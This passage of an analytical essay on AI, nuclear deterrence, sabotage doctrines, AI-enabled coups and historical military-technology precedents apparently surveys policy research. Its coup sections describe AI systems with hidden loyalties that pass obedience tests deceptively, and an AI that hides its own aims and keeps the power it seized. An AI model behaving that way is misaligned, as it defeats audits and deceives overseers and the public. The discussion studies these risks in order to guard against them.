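No one can test a cyberattack on a real nuclear command network without risking an accidental war, according to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview. Some states also have systems meant to retaliate even if an enemy destroys the network. Fearon adds that states can keep their nuclear networks physically separate from all others.

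Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Fearon doubts that anyone could trust such a complex shield without testing it against a full-scale attack. The enemy could also switch to weapons that don't fly, such as small nuclear devices smuggled into the attacker's territory.

Fearon argues more broadly that nobody can plan sensibly if they assume a hypothetical AI can do anything that physics allows. He suggests some limits. If a general chooses between plans of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the plan before the order goes out. Nor can an AI reliably forecast a complex event that happens only once, such as a first strike, because there are no earlier cases to learn from.

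The best counterargument is that most of these countermeasures take years. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change the conclusion. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written largely at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, describes how slowly the US deterrent changes. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade. Meanwhile, AI can try thousands of solutions with few resources to any problem whose answers are easy to check. The paper's examples include new ways of detecting undersea vehicles.

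Generous and colleagues suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, including some that the United States has developed but never deployed. They admit that this could start an arms race. In November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority, though they warned that any country with one would keep it secret. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also argues that a large enough lead in AI could threaten the nuclear balance.

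Together these arguments suggest that a reliable disarming strike is unlikely if rivals have time to respond, but much harder to rule out if they have only months. Even partial progress toward that capability would be dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a state that fears for its arsenal to move closer to hair-trigger alert and to react to more ambiguous warnings. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the possibility that states with less time to decide would let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. That might preserve their ability to retaliate, but it would add another way for war to start by accident.

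### Deterrence by sabotage

Like Katzke and Futerman, Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence rather than wait to find out whether it would bring lasting dominance. They call the resulting balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each state would know that rivals would sabotage its bid for dominance, so none would make one.

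The escalation would go roughly as follows. States already spy on each other's AI projects. If a project looked threatening, they would signal their alarm and then launch cyberattacks to disrupt it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes physical strikes on the project's chips and power supplies as the last resort. To keep the escalation under control, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to discuss the steps in advance, build data centres far from cities, and develop ways to verify what each data centre is doing.

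MAIM bears only a limited resemblance to nuclear deterrence, because a state sabotages a rival's AI project before it is finished instead of retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM with US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that it therefore doesn't need certain retaliation, or even proof of who carried out the sabotage.

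Deterrence requires states to see what their rivals are doing. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that chips, data centres and computing power are poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms. Arnold fears that a state might attack a rival that is only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, or might miss a real breakthrough. Monitoring also requires spying, and a spy who can observe a project can often steal from it.

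Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier development needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. They also say that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that MAIM would overcome the danger. Observers can judge a data centre's size from its heat, but they can learn little from it about whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or to design the next generation of AI.

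A second dispute concerns red lines, the actions that would trigger sabotage. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, a nuclear attack, while AI has no equally clear one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that deterrence needs some level of progress that states can both detect and interrupt in time.

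Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the red line. They add that vague lines can deter, noting that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to severe cyberattacks without saying exactly how severe, and that no rival has tested the threat. Another critic, David Abecassis, objects that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years under most projections.

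That reply weakens their wider argument. If the climb takes years, rivals have time for sabotage, but they also have time to catch up by ordinary means, which makes dominance less likely and sabotage less necessary. Dominance is more plausible if the climb takes only days, but sabotage is then much harder. MAIM works best between these extremes, when rivals can see the danger and stop it but can't simply match the leader.

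Abecassis and a group at the research organisation RAND also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state would lose its project whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still raise the cost of racing, and that a state which pressed on would reveal its intentions.

The threatened state may also strike early. Arnold describes how each side could conclude that its rival is about to attack and therefore attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals. They say superintelligence creates this temptation anyway, and that agreed steps would make it easier to manage.

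Whether MAIM is better than an uncontrolled race matters less if safer options exist. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the US AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less and a rival's breakthrough would matter less. Their approach is suitable if the first state to develop AGI gains a large but temporary lead, but resilience may only delay defeat if that lead is decisive.

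### Dominance among RAND's five problems

RAND's own list of dangers gives dominance a smaller place. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI could cause five kinds of trouble:

1. A "wonder weapon" appears suddenly, such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to retaliate in kind.
2. The balance of power shifts because some states adopt AGI better than others.
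3. People without expertise learn to make dangerous weapons.
4. AI systems act as independent powers, possibly beyond human control.
5. The race itself makes countries more likely to fight.

The wonder weapon, which is closest to Bostrom's decisive advantage, favours whoever invents it. A shift in the balance of power favours whoever adopts AGI widely and manages it well. Mitre says military history suggests adoption matters more than invention, which would give a state that came second a real chance. RAND similarly argues in a July 2026 report that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they withstood the disruption it caused better than others.

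Fearon thinks neither the wonder weapon nor the shift in power is likely enough to justify an intense arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He worries more about weapons of mass destruction in the hands of small groups.

### Evidence that could decide between the camps

The dominance and replacement doctrines differ on things that people can observe before superintelligence arrives. Dominance becomes more plausible if AI takes over most AI research and the leading project then pulls further ahead each month, and less plausible if rivals keep matching each new model within a few months. Production time also matters, because a state that can design a weapon with AI in weeks but needs years to build it in large numbers would find it hard to use a short lead.

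Evidence about control would distinguish the dominance doctrine from the extinction doctrine. Useful evidence would show whether the methods that keep today's AI obedient still work on more capable systems, particularly when those systems design their own successors.

Navies can test part of the nuclear question on their own fleets. If a navy could repeatedly find all of its quietest submarines at once, while their crews used decoys and jamming, Winter-Levy's case would be much weaker. The navy would probably keep the result secret, but others might notice if it suddenly changed how it hid its submarines.

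No country can test a complete disarming strike without starting a war, so leaders would have to act on what they believed. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, stresses that a state might attack because it believed its rival would soon be capable of such a strike, even if that capability was a fantasy. This uncertainty could also restrain an attacker. Lalwani asks whether a US president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

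## Theory: how a few people inside a state could take sole control

Even if the first state to build superintelligence never dominates its rivals, the people commanding the system could come to dominate their own country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how this form of AI misuse could lead to a coup. They consider future AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

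### Why rulers have needed other people

Even dictators need soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to run the economy, and all of these people can refuse. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

American soldiers have a legal duty to disobey unlawful orders. Ghiotto (2025) argues that this duty should be the final check on a president who orders the military to kill a political rival or seize the government. Even if the president is immune from prosecution, the order is still unlawful.

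*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) points out that officials have other reasons to resist. They have moral and political commitments of their own, the law protects their jobs if they refuse to break it, and a later government could prosecute them if they do break it. By default, none of this would apply to an AI system, nor would the system talk to the press. The My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib came to light because people inside the military spoke up, but governments will design their AI to keep secrets.

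If AI replaced most soldiers and officials, carrying out an illegal order could require the cooperation of only a handful of people instead of thousands.

### How the danger could arise in a defence ministry

Forethought identifies three risk factors: AI that is loyal to an institution's leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

Military AI could end up loyal to a leader without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, tension with a rival power leads a military to buy robots to replace human soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and there is pressure to deploy them quickly. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out illegal orders.

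According to the report, military AI in 2025 was designed only to follow instructions, and its human operators were responsible for using it legally. If a ministry removed the operators without changing the design, nobody would be responsible for checking whether an order was legal. Davidson told AXRP that an army of robots loyal to the president would go against the intention of the US Constitution, but he wasn't confident that its text forbids one.

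An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the ministry while serving someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI developer, though it could also be an official, an employee or a foreign state. Militaries test what they buy, but the loyalty might have entered the developer's own systems long before, and those systems might then have helped design the military ones. As of April 2025, researchers could train only crude, easily discovered deception into AI. Forethought expects detection methods to improve too, but fears that auditors will have weaker AI than the developer they inspect.

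As a sensible precaution, a government might restrict its most dangerous hacking tools to a few senior officials, who would then have abilities that nobody else could match. In another scenario, a president uses such tools to take over the military's robots after a dispute with the legislature. A leader could also abuse procurement rules to build a personal guard in secret, even if the regular army had no robots.

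The factors reinforce each other. For example, an official with exclusive access could ask the AI how to persuade the military to adopt systems loyal to that official.

If this happened in the country that led the world in AI, the coup's leader might inherit a global-scale AI system. Forethought suggests that such a person could eventually control the rest of the world, but this depends on the country gaining lasting dominance over its rivals.

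### Whether one person could control enough force

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that military coups depend on what soldiers expect each other to do. Davidson told AXRP that soldiers don't want to fight their own side and want to be with the winner. Plotters therefore try to make the coup look as if it has already succeeded. They seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them, or they gather the commanders and declare that everyone present has agreed. If nobody objects, the claim starts to look true.

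Davidson thinks a coup could succeed with 10 percent of an automated force if the other 90 percent did nothing. An AI system designed to stay out of politics might not intervene. Forethought adds that historical coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a military would not have to be fully automated to be at risk.

AI could also lead members of the military to expect a coup to succeed. In one scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. A few plotters hack it and use it to tell the whole military at once that the coup has broad support and has already happened.

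Singh's theory also suggests that the remaining human soldiers might stop a coup if they had a trustworthy way to communicate. They could learn that only machines and a few plotters were behind it, and each would then expect the others to resist. A partly automated military is probably much safer if its human units don't depend on the same AI for their information.

Armed forces are also divided into an army, navy and air force, each with its own commanders, equipment and suppliers. Davidson accepts that a real automated force would consist of hundreds of different AI systems interacting in complicated ways, and that contractors and security officers would be looking for flaws and foreign spies. A company might be unable to keep hidden control of the whole force.

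This obstacle is weaker against a head of state. A president already commands every service and can openly demand obedient systems, so there is no secret to discover. The main protection is then political opposition from legislators, judges and officers, who would have to object before the systems were in place.

Coups are common in some countries but rare in established democracies. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Davidson worries more about leaders who remove the checks on their power step by step, as in Venezuela. He thinks the risk is very large in China and Russia because their leaders have already removed many of these checks.

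Davidson estimates the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, but calls the number "very made up". He reasons that a coup would require perhaps two uncertain steps, each with around a 40 percent chance, which gives 16 percent. He then wonders whether the total should be higher, since either a company or a president might try. The estimate mainly shows how seriously he takes the danger.

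### Whether the AI would hand over the power

Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, suggests that plotters should be afraid of their own AI. A company that can build a system with a hidden loyalty knows that AI can conceal its aims. The system might also be hiding aims of its own from the company, and might keep whatever power it seized. Filan thinks even a 5 percent chance of this should deter executives who already have comfortable lives.

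Davidson replies that an AI can be able to deceive without tending to do so. The company might have better tests than outsiders and good evidence that the AI was obedient. He also expects people to be able to build hidden loyalties into an AI before an AI could hide its own aims, because a large research effort can achieve far more than a single system working alone. He accepts that a company worried about losing control would hesitate to spread its AI through the military, but expects that many companies will not be worried enough.

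A head of state could make the same mistake. If the leader wrongly believed the AI was obedient, the coup might succeed and the AI might take over afterwards. Misuse would then have led to loss of control. The plotters would also find it hard to check whether the AI was obedient, because most of the people who could help them would oppose the coup. Filan's point therefore gives plotters a good reason to stop, but a reckless plotter might ignore it.

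### One Western project or several

A national AGI project of the kind Aschenbrenner predicts would put the strongest AI under a single chain of command. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how merging the West's AGI projects would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

If Western companies merged their AI work into one US project, they would no longer race each other, although teams inside the project still might. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research, and those reasons would disappear. Pooling compute could increase the US lead over China, but China might merge its own projects in response, and bureaucracy could slow the American one. Pausing would also be politically harder for a government that had justified its project by the need to beat China.

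A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the government. It would also be a more tempting target, so serious attacks might come earlier. Forethought suggests that merging projects may do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and the strongest motive. The government could also require or provide strong security for several separate projects.

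Rival companies have the expertise to notice abuse and a commercial interest in exposing it. They also sell AI widely, which gives the rest of society more power. A single AI project would have less reason to share its best systems and would work more closely with the government.

The number of people who must agree before anyone can abuse this power is harder to judge. Suppose, with invented figures, that each project's head has a 10 percent chance of being willing to attempt a coup, independently of the others. With three projects, the chance that all three heads are willing is 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one is willing is 27 percent. Having several projects is therefore safer only if the others can detect and stop a coup attempt by one of them. They probably could if their AI was about equally strong, but they would add little protection if one project was far ahead.

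Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it concentrates power. It says this guess could be wrong if, for example, the government can't secure several projects or regulation fails to restrain competition. It also thinks that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than the number of projects. In the later AXRP interview, Davidson said that a carefully designed single project might reduce the risk of a coup compared with the situation in 2025, when there were few checks on AI companies. He thought that several well-regulated projects would be better still.

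Forethought disputes the claim that rising training costs make merging AGI projects inevitable, because two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. The government can also be closely involved without merging the projects, as it is with defence contractors. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers an arrangement in which several governments develop AGI together.

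### What a safe central project would need

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the US government should run such a project, but lists seven features it would need:

1. Channels for reporting dangerous capabilities and raising disagreements.
2. Rules for pausing development.
3. A board with legal power over key decisions.
4. An internal audit team, and a separate team that estimates the risk.
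5. A division that follows rival states' progress and plans for crises, including an attempt to seize power from inside the project.
6. Research into ways of verifying international agreements.
7. Limits on using AI to automate AI research.

Civilians would lead the board, and its members would be technical experts. Congress would authorize it to approve or block the training of large new models and their use inside the project. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present evidence that it was safe to continue, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Checkpoints would include the start of training, the first use of a model inside the project, and any decision to give the model access to more systems.

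Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing members roughly the way the United States chooses the board that oversees safety at its nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no party may hold more than three seats. If a supermajority meant four votes out of five, a project would need at least one vote from outside the largest party to pass a checkpoint.

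Junior staff could stop a training run without approval if they saw an immediate danger, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it. More senior people would have to approve longer pauses. Staff could also dispute a safety decision anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to resolve the dispute.

These measures mostly address accidents and loss of control. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to judge technical safety and leave decisions about strategic use to others, partly to keep the board from gaining too much power. The wider danger of concentrated power is outside the paper's scope. A model that obeyed its commanders perfectly might therefore pass the board's technical checks and still be well suited to a coup.

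### AI that refuses illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. It calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". Earlier scholars imagined translating a few rules into computer code, but current AI can read and reason about ordinary legal texts. The paper proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents and, in high-stakes settings such as government, requiring designers to make their agents obey those duties.

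The idea extends an old legal principle, explained in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), that a person who acts for someone else is still independently bound by the law. Suing the government afterwards is a weaker safeguard, because immunity rules often protect the state and its agents. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, say that before giving AI agents any power, governments should verify that they will refuse illegal instructions.

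This would help most with orders that are plainly illegal, such as an order to arrest the legislature. Unclear cases are much harder. Forethought considers several ways an AI system could interpret an ambiguous rule, and each could give somebody too much power:

- If it follows the intentions of whoever wrote the rule, the writer gains hidden influence.
- If it always defers to a court or committee, that body could stage a coup.
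- If it relies on its own reading, it might accept a loophole that no reasonable person would.

Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they acted in good faith. That might work for many disputes, though people would still disagree about what good faith requires.

A leader who fills the courts with supporters and rewrites the law may also be able to make every step of a takeover legal, and law-following AI would then assist. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether the US needs reforms to keep biased opinions by the executive's own lawyers from justifying harmful uses of AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that much of the law depends on human ideas such as intent, and that acts that are harmless when people do them may be harmful when AI does them at superhuman speed or scale.

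Strict obedience to the law also has a drawback. Filan points out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson agrees that an automated military would have some response to a constitutional crisis built in, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

### Shared access, divided command and independent audit

Forethought recommends sharing some AI abilities more widely than others. The public could use most AI for planning and analysis. Hacking tools would go first to people who protect critical systems, so they could fix weaknesses. Only a few people would use AI that designs weapons, and several parts of government, including the legislature, would oversee them.

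The report also proposes dividing command of automated weapons. Human officers could each control a small group of weapons, or orders to a large group could require approval from several people, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. More tentatively, the report suggests forbidding fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. That would leave the operations most likely to matter in a coup to human soldiers, who can refuse orders.

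Using several suppliers makes hidden loyalties less dangerous. Davidson gives the example of a robot controlled by one company's AI that another company's AI can shut down. But the companies must develop their AI separately, because two companies that rely on the same underlying model could share a flaw.

Independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties in an AI system that ordinary tests of obedience might miss, since the system could behave well only because it had learned to pass the tests. Forethought wants auditors to have access to the model's internals, its training data and preferably the training code. If there were only one leading project, auditors might have to rely on that project's own AI to help inspect its systems.

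A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that contracts are harder to change because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own, and that many people would seize power only if it were easy. Contracts offer little protection if the supplier has already accepted an "any lawful use" term, which Anthropic refused to do. Leaders could also respond to the fear of a coup by putting their allies in charge of AI companies and audits. This would look like a precaution but concentrate power further.

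## History: technologies that armed forces led and technologies they did not

Long before AI, states tried to get ahead with powerful technologies, keep them from others and place them under one command. Six cases from the past 150 years can be compared on payment, knowledge, exclusivity and command. The first three bear on step 3 of the argument, in which defence leaders get AI first or keep it from others. Command bears on step 4.

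| Case | Who paid | Who held the knowledge | How long it stayed exclusive | Under one command? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | US government, with British and Canadian help | An army-run project | Four years | Yes |
| Public-key cryptography | British government, then academic institutions | A British intelligence agency and its allies, then everyone | Three to six years | No |
| SAGE air defence | US Air Force | A university laboratory and companies | Briefly if at all, since civilians built it | Yes |
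| Perimeter launch system | Soviet state | Soviet military and weapons designers | Secret until the early 1990s | Yes |
| Strategic Computing | Pentagon | Universities and companies | Never exclusive | No |
| Electricity | Mostly private investors | Civilian firms and engineers | Never exclusive | No |

### Two secrets that lasted a few years

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for a national AGI project. The US Army's Corps of Engineers ran it, and nearly 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the project cost $1.89 billion through 1945, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. That was roughly a third of what the United States spent on tanks during the war.

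More than 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, received 4 percent. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog finds this striking because people talk about the project as if most of it had happened at Los Alamos.

Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was roughly a copy of it. But the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium, which cost more than designing the bomb. It tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test.

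Theft would help a rival more with AI than with nuclear weapons. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the results of its expensive training, which is somewhat like getting the plutonium along with the bomb's blueprint. The thief would still need a lot of compute to run the model widely or train a successor.

The United States did not dominate the Soviet Union during the four years when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when they had no such weapons. The bomb was a great military advantage, but American leaders could not make it decisive because their arsenal was small and they did not want another world war.

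The second secret was a mathematical idea. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armed forces needed vast numbers of keys. James Ellis worked on this problem at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone thought it obvious that secure communication needed a shared secret. In 1970 he proved that it was possible without one, but he had no practical method.

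Clifford Cocks found a method in 1973, about six weeks after joining GCHQ. He worked out its basis at home overnight, according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers and gives everyone their product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting the message requires the primes, which are very hard to work out from the product if they are large enough. Ellis's colleague Malcolm Williamson soon found another method.

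Academics knew nothing of this. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in June 1976 and a working method in November. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method as Cocks. GCHQ had the general idea about six years before the academics and Cocks's method a little over three years before them.

GCHQ gained little from its lead. It told its allies about Cocks's method but decided the method was too expensive to use with the computers of the time. It also misjudged how close the outsiders were. In July 1976 Ellis wrote in a classified paper that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their scheme work, but they worked it out a month later, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*. By 1979 a mathematician at the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, had warned that outsiders would certainly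 erode the agency's technical advantage.

Frontier AI partly resembles both the atomic bomb, which required enormous factories, and public-key cryptography, which required a few good mathematicians. Training methods can spread as easily as the cryptography did, but the chips and power needed to use them are scarce. Keeping those methods secret is therefore unlikely to protect a lead for long unless the leader also has far more hardware.

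### Systems built for a single command

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), which defended North America against Soviet bombers, was the first large-scale computerised network for military command. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, founded in 1951 to develop an air defence system, designed SAGE, and IBM built its computers. The computers combined data from many radar sites into a single picture of the airspace and helped direct the response of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command. The first centre opened in 1958, and the system ran into the 1980s.

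SAGE met one part of the definition of a global-scale AI system because it served a single command. But it covered only a continent, did one kind of work, and left important decisions to operators at consoles. It is still good evidence that frightened defence leaders will pay for a vast computer system and connect it to one headquarters. A university and private companies held most of the expertise, so a military can command a system without leading the technology behind it.

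In August 1957, ten months before the first SAGE centre opened, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, a new threat that SAGE could not stop.

Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand, went into service in 1985 so that the Soviet Union could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders before they could give the order. The system, which Russia still has, uses sensors to detect the light, radioactivity, ground shocks and pressure of nuclear explosions. It can then send a launch order to missile silos and command posts.

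Sources disagree about how much Perimeter does without people. Former Soviet officers said after the Cold War that leaders had to switch it on during a crisis. If the sensors then detected an attack and contact with the leadership was lost, a small crew in a bunker decided whether to launch. On this account, Soviet leaders automated attack detection and the transmission of the launch order, but left people to decide whether to activate the system and whether to launch.

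A system like Perimeter could make a leader more patient, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even a successful first strike has less reason to act on a warning that might be false. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, suspected a false alarm and waited for confirmation, which never came. Sunlight on high clouds had set off the warning. But if Perimeter launched without its crew, nobody would be able to question a false alarm as Petrov did.

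Perimeter came close to having worldwide reach and authority to act, though it could perform only one task. Soviet leaders delegated that authority for a situation in which they expected to be dead and there would otherwise be no response. Defence leaders might give AI more authority on similar grounds if they believed people were too slow to respond to an enemy's AI. Perimeter suggests they would try to keep a person at the last step, but it does not show whether they would do so for thousands of small decisions a day.

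### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

The closest precedent for a military push to build advanced AI is the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993. It was a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research. DARPA's computing office had grown out of SAGE, because its first large computer was a spare that the Air Force had bought as a backup for the network.

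DARPA's official 1983 plan, *Strategic Computing*, promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" for critical problems in defence. The historians Roland and Shiman (2002), in a book also titled *Strategic Computing*, describe the goal as machines that could see, hear, speak and think like people.

Fear of a rival helped it get funding, as we would expect from step 2. The rival was Japan, a US ally whose government had announced a "Fifth Generation" computer project. Roland and Shiman write that many members of Congress found this more alarming than the Soviet Union.

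DARPA arranged the work as a pyramid of layers that had to function together. Better ways of designing and making chips would support faster computers, which would run better AI software. The top layer consisted of three products: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots, and software to help the Navy manage battles.

The two men who launched the programme disagreed about how to run it. Robert Kahn, who conceived it, wanted to fund promising research and follow where it led. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted fixed products and deadlines that he could use to win support from Congress and the armed services. Both left in 1985 without resolving the disagreement. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, none of which lasted long.

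The software also fell short. The planned products relied on expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), which improved too slowly. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, shifted support from them to new kinds of computer, which were doing better. By the end, the programme's goal had changed from machine intelligence to high-performance computing. It closed on 30 June 1993, after spending just over $1 billion. When Carnegie Mellon University put one of its self-driving vehicles on the road, the vehicle used a laptop that had not come from the programme.

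"Failure" may be too strong a word. *Computer technology*, John Alic's 2003 review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the term would be misleading because new military systems take 15 or 20 years to reach the field and useful results can appear in unexpected places. Another review, *ARPA and SCI*, suggests that it was too early to achieve many of the goals.

Roland and Shiman give evidence for two explanations of DARPA's failure, immature technology and changing managers with conflicting aims. If the technology was the main cause, the case is a poor guide to a military AI project today, because current models can do much of what DARPA wanted. If management was the main cause, a new project could fail in the same way. DARPA had ample money, a clear goal and a frightened Congress, but it did not achieve machine intelligence before everyone else.

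### How electricity spread through armed forces

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, think scholars too often compare AI with single weapons. They treat it as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer. Such a technology keeps improving, has many uses in many fields, and brings its full benefits only when people redesign other things around it. Factories, for example, gained little from replacing one steam engine with one electric motor until they gave each machine its own motor.

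Ding and Dafoe therefore expect a general-purpose technology to help armed forces directly, through many modest improvements rather than one decisive weapon, and indirectly, by making the country's industry more productive. They expect both effects to take decades.

Electricity fits this pattern fairly well. It gave armed forces searchlights, telegraphs, telephones, radio and better control of their guns. It did not give them the death rays that people at the time expected, or the electrical machine that the inventor of the Gatling gun imagined could kill whole armies. Electric motors supplied under 5 percent of the power used in US manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919. Electrified factories made mass production possible. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and four years later its factories were producing 30,000 a year.

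Armed forces were slow to adopt electricity. Practical dynamos (electric generators) appeared in the 1870s, but it took until 1914 for half of the British battle fleet to have centrally directed guns. Germany's air force did not have a full set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899, but took about 15 years to integrate it because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Radio did reduce that authority, since it allowed officials on land to give orders to captains who had previously made their own decisions. Electricity therefore helped concentrate command inside navies, even though they had not led its development or kept others from using it.

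Writers disagree about how this kind of diffusion affects the balance between states. Ding and Dafoe quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who argued in 2018 that if commercial firms drive AI and military algorithms resemble civilian ones, AI could spread quickly to armed forces everywhere. First movers would then find it hard to keep their lead, and the gap between the United States and China would narrow. Horowitz allowed for exceptions if the most important military uses came only from military research, or if only the richest countries could afford the compute. His earlier work belongs to a literature that explains an armed force's adoption of new technology by how much money it has and how well it can reorganise itself.

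Ding and Dafoe agree that civilians lead general-purpose technologies, but they conclude that countries with a strong civilian industry gain a military advantage. They argue that an army needs more than dynamos to electrify. It also needs engineers, suppliers and repair crews in every branch, and it can get them only from a strong civilian industry.

Their main evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia. The Russian military was open to new technology. It jammed Japanese radio signals in 1904, a pioneering use of electronic warfare, and it trained scientists, paid for research and promoted a domestic electrical industry. But that industry depended on foreign parts, and the First World War cut off the imports. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned the Russians' marching orders from unprotected Russian messages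 and captured 100,000 men. Britain, with a much stronger electrical industry, was good at sending its own signals and reading German ones.

Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the gap. To test this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills. Russia came much closer to Britain there, with 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some of them as good as any foreign design. This suggests that poverty and bad organisation do not fully explain the gap. But those submarines also used electricity, and Russia relied on Germany for their engines, which weakens the test. It is also a single comparison between two countries.

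Horowitz's account implies that AI would become less concentrated among states, while Ding and Dafoe's implies that it could stay concentrated in the few states with large AI industries. Under either account, an armed force is unlikely to build a lasting lead alone, which supports the critics on step 3. Ding and Dafoe also support the critics' point about late adoption. They calculate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s.

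That date is probably the weakest part of the analogy. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge evidence that the wait for a new technology's benefits has shortened over time. Much of electricity's delay came from training engineers and redesigning equipment, and capable AI can do some of the equivalent work by writing software and teaching its users. AI would do less to overcome resistance from officers who oppose a system because it weakens their authority.

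### Why these cases cannot give a base rate

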